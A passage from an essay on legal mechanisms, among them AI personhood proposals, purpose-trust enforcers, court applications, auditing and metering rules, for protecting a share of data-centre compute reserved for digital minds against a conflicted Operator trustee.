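Delaware is considering the opposite course. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay, who heads an AI company, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, propose an "artificial intelligence company" run by an AI agent. Such a company could hold property and sue in its own name at the agent's direction, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Jenkins (2026) expects the bill to reach the legislature in 2027.

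A company of this kind could be a beneficiary because it would be a legal person. But the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft of the bill, would require it to have a single owner, an existing Delaware entity with the technical ability to terminate the AI agent. If the Operator were the owner, the beneficiary would be the trustee's subsidiary, and the trustee could switch off the agent that gave the order to sue. An independent owner would remove that problem, but that owner would also need supervision.

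### Granting one right at a time

A legislature could give an AI system some of the rights and responsibilities of a person without giving it all of them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons and can grant separately. An AI system could be liable for damages, for instance, without having a vote. It would need to be "addressable", meaning others could identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A registry could make this possible, much as it does for companies.

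The two main examples show why the contents of the bundle matter. Courts can treat a ship as a defendant, seize it and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, because its owners may be far away or hard to identify. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 mainly so that people would have obligations towards it. For the share, a digital mind would need only a status like the river's, and perhaps only the right to have the trust's terms enforced on its behalf.

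Leibo and colleagues contrast owners, who can usually sell, alter or destroy an AI system, with guardians, who owe the system a fiduciary duty. The Operator might both own the digital minds' software and act as guardian of their compute. It could then end a mind's claim by deleting the mind. Guardianship would do little to protect the minds' share of compute unless the law also limited what the Operator could do as owner.

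Guardians can also have competing loyalties. The Whanganui River has two guardians, one chosen by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the government. The government also owns just over half of Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the river's upper reaches to generate electricity. So a government with a stake in the diversion chooses one of the river's guardians, though that person may be perfectly independent.

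Leibo and colleagues would base policy on reducing conflict among humans, not on what AI systems might feel. This is a weakness, because a community that grants a right for its usefulness could withdraw it as soon as electricity runs short. Other writers look for a firmer basis in what a mind is like. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes three necessary conditions: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. He finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive. If standing depended on such conditions, the Operator could dispute them at the start of every lawsuit, and a court might spend years on them before it examined any meter readings. The practical approach of Leibo and colleagues therefore works better for bringing a trustee to court, even if the case for setting aside a share has to rest on something else.

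In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object that almost any rights for AI would lead towards a society in which humans lose power. They want humans to keep control of AI systems and cite Delaware's proposal as a step in the wrong direction. Their objection is strongest against AI systems that own companies or direct lawsuits, and much weaker against a human enforcer who can only make a human trustee keep to the terms of a trust.

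### Who could sue instead

English courts allowed a few trusts for animals before any statute did. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. His executor agreed to look after her and could keep whatever he did not spend. If he neglected her, the people entitled to the rest of the estate could complain to the court. The executor therefore competed with the mare for the money, and nobody was responsible for representing her.

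Modern laws at least provide for an enforcer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the enforcer | Likely competing interest | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal trust under the Uniform Trust Code | The trust's terms, or a court if they name nobody | The settlor may pick an ally | The animal's life |
| Other purpose trust under the code | The trust's terms, or a court if they name nobody | The settlor may pick an ally | 21 years, unless a state allows longer |
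| Cayman Islands special trust | The trust's terms or a court | The settlor may pick an ally | None |
| Charity | Voters in most American states, who elect the attorney general | Voters use the same electricity | None |

Section 408, which covers animals, is a useful model, though it would not cover software. It lets anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A similar rule for digital minds would let a welfare organisation go to court if the Operator had chosen its own lawyer as enforcer. The organisation would still consist of humans who use energy, but it would have no stake in the Operator.

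Section 409 covers other purposes, which could include the welfare of digital minds, but it leaves out that safeguard. Its time limit is also awkward because nobody could enforce a trust created in 2027 after 2048, and the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds would exist by 2050 at only 50%.

Under both sections, a court can release property that it thinks the purpose does not need. Courts have used such powers freely. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, a New York judge cut the amount to $2 million. Under the code, the surplus goes back to the settlor unless the trust's terms direct it elsewhere. If the Operator set up the share, it would gain by persuading a judge that digital minds needed less. The terms should therefore send any surplus to someone who does not compete for compute.

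The Cayman Islands created their special trusts by statute in 1997. Only an enforcer can sue the trustee of one. Even a human beneficiary cannot sue as a beneficiary, so a digital mind would not be at a disadvantage because it is not a legal person. The enforcer normally has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly, and at least one trustee must generally be a regulated trust company, so the Operator could not simply hold the share alone. But if the data centre were in Ohio, an Ohio court would still have to enforce any order against the data centre.

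None of these laws guarantees that the enforcer is independent. Jersey, which has similar trusts, forbids a trustee from being its own enforcer, but an Operator could satisfy that rule by appointing a friend. It would be better if a court appointed the enforcer for a fixed term and she were paid from the share. The Operator should not be able to dismiss her.

Charitable trusts rely on public officials to enforce them. English judges accepted animal welfare as a charitable purpose partly because kindness to animals makes people more humane, and a trust for digital minds in general might qualify by analogy. In the United States, a state's attorney general would then enforce it, but attorneys general can face political pressure to act against a charity's interests. In 2002, the Pennsylvania trust that supports a boarding school for poor children considered selling its controlling stake in the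 Hershey chocolate company, which made up more than half its assets. The sale would have spread the money over safer investments for the benefit of the children, who could not vote. Many local people feared it would lead to job losses, and the attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block it. An attorney general choosing between digital minds and a cheaper electricity supply would be under similar pressure.

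### What a trustee can ask a court to do

The enforcer's lawsuit is usually a last resort, because a trustee that knows it has a conflict can go to court first. In *Public Trustee v Cooper* (1999), Mr Justice Hart set out four kinds of application, using a list another English judge drew up in 1995.

In the first kind of case, the trustee asks the court whether it has the power to do something. For example, the Operator might ask whether the 20 MW in its deed is measured at the servers or at the grid connection.

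In the second, the trustee has the power to act and has decided how to use it, but wants the court's approval because the decision is so important. If the Operator planned to rent 5 MW of the share to an outside company for ten years, the judge would ask whether a reasonable trustee could have reached that decision and whether a conflict of interest had affected it, but would not choose the tenant.

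In the third, the trustee surrenders the decision to the court. Judges accept this only for a good reason, such as a deadlock between trustees or a conflict of interest. If the Operator wanted the 5 MW for itself, it could ask the judge to decide whether the share should rent it out at all. The judge would then need all the information a good trustee would want, and the Operator would have to supply most of it.

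The fourth kind is ordinary litigation, in which someone attacks what the trustee has already done.

Hart also thought that a conflicted trustee that believes it can still decide fairly should usually put the decision before the court in advance, with the opposing interests properly represented. Otherwise, it might later have to prove both that its decision was reasonable and that the conflict had not influenced it. This is a strong reason to appoint the enforcer at the start, because the judge would hear only the Operator if nobody argued for digital minds.

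Before approving a sale or lease to the trustee itself, a court will normally want an independent valuation, and the valuer should see the Operator's sales forecasts as well as market rents. A judge could also borrow a condition from land sales, where the buyer sometimes promises to pay more if the land soon proves more valuable. If the Operator rented the 5 MW for $50 million and resold its use within a year at a price based on a $70 million rent, it would owe the share another $20 million. The Operator would therefore gain much less by hiding a large customer.

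### Accounts and removal

A trustee must keep accounts, and a court can order it to produce them. The enforcer can then ask the court to disallow a payment the trustee should not have made, or to add a receipt it should have obtained. In version B of the invented example, the Operator's account would show $30 million in rent. The enforcer could ask the court to treat the rent as $50 million, and if the court agreed, the Operator would owe the difference.

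Accounts for the share should list energy as well as money. Over a year, 175,200 MWh should come in. If digital minds used 131,400 MWh and the Operator used 43,800 MWh, the accounts should show both figures and the hours when each used the energy, since energy is worth far more in some hours than in others.

The leading case on removing a trustee is *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), an appeal to the Privy Council from South Africa. A beneficiary alleged overcharging and other misconduct by the board managing her father's estate. Lord Blackburn said the court's main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries. Bad feeling between them and a trustee is not enough by itself to justify removal, but it counts when the trustee's conduct of the trust has caused it. The Privy Council removed the board without deciding all the accusations against it.

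By this standard, an enforcer would not have to prove that the Operator was dishonest. If the Operator repeatedly sent readings late and disputed every request, a court might decide that someone else would manage the share better. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an enforcer has the same rights as a beneficiary with a substantial interest and so can ask for removal.

But removal would take less control from the Operator than from an ordinary trustee, because the Operator would still own the building. A new trustee would depend on the Operator for power, cooling and security, and the Operator could delay repairs to the share's servers while promptly repairing its own. The trust should therefore give any successor the right to enter the site, read the meters and hire its own engineers.

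### A routine for the Operator

Most decisions about the share would be too small or too quick for a court, but the trust's terms could sort them in advance. Every figure in this suggested routine is an assumption.

The Operator's meters at each server rack would send a reading straight to an outside auditor every five minutes. The electricity company's meter at the grid connection would provide a check outside the Operator's control. If it recorded 100 MW and the Operator's meters accounted for only 97 MW, the auditor would have to find out where the other 3 MW went.

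The enforcer would choose the auditor, who would earn a fixed fee from the share. How auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

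The Operator's own use of the share would need approval according to its size.

| Use of the share by the Operator | Who decides | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 MW at a time and 2,000 MWh a year | A pricing rule in the trust's terms, which the auditor checks afterwards | The use may go ahead |
| More than that, up to 5 MW for up to 90 days | The enforcer, within three days | The answer is no |
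| Anything larger or longer | A court | The answer is no |

The limits have to apply to the Operator's total use. Otherwise, it could sign five leases of 0.9 MW each and take 4.5 MW without asking anyone. The yearly limit matters too, since 0.9 MW for a year comes to 7,884 MWh, while 5 MW for a day is 120 MWh.

If the Operator and the enforcer disagreed about who was entitled to some capacity, digital minds would keep it until someone decided the dispute. The opposite default would reward the Operator for taking compute first and arguing later. In a six-month dispute over 5 MW, digital minds would then lose 21,900 MWh that nobody could give back, whereas the Operator's loss under the first default would be money that a court could order repaid. The hospital emergency exception suggested for the Agency could also apply here.

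### Whether the routine would keep up

With a reading every five minutes, the Operator would divide the site's power 105,120 times a year. A judge cannot take part in every division, and English judges have refused to supervise trustees that closely. In *Re Allen-Meyrick's Will Trusts* (1966), trustees who could not agree on payments to a widower asked the court to take over their discretion for the future. Mr Justice Buckley refused, but was willing to decide particular questions if the trustees brought each one to him as it arose.

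A court can, however, approve a formula and appoint someone to apply it. When the U.S. Supreme Court settled a dispute over the Delaware River in 1954, it provided for a river master from the U.S. Geological Survey. The river master directs daily releases of water from New York City's reservoirs to maintain a set flow downstream, and the states can return to the court if the arrangement stops working. A "compute master" could apply a formula to the share in the same way, as long as the formula covered most situations.

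The routine above would work badly for some of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 idle hours, the enforcer could approve 5 MW, but the other 15 MW would need court approval, which might not come in time. The share would then lose about $17 million at the example's market rent. The enforcer should therefore have power to rent out any amount once the auditor confirms that no digital mind can use it. A rule that the court had approved beforehand would set the price.

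The court would also depend heavily on the Operator's data. Power meters cannot show whether a server is running a digital mind or a customer's work under a false label. The auditor could test this by inspecting randomly chosen jobs without warning. If the Operator diverted 5 of the 20 MW, about a quarter of the share's jobs would carry false labels, assuming that jobs were of similar size. Twenty checks would then have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% of the jobs were falsely labeled, twenty checks would have an 18% chance, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

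An auditor can learn little from random checks about whether digital minds needed the compute, and might have only the Operator's account to go on. For example, the Operator might report that 25 minds had asked to pause. The auditor should be able to ask the minds directly, though the Operator could have trained them to give the answer it wanted.

The judge is also human and may prefer human users. The rule of necessity would probably let her hear the case, but it would not remove that preference. A fixed share of 20 MW at the servers limits the effect of any such preference, because she would need to know only what the meters recorded. She could enforce the trust without believing that digital minds matter.
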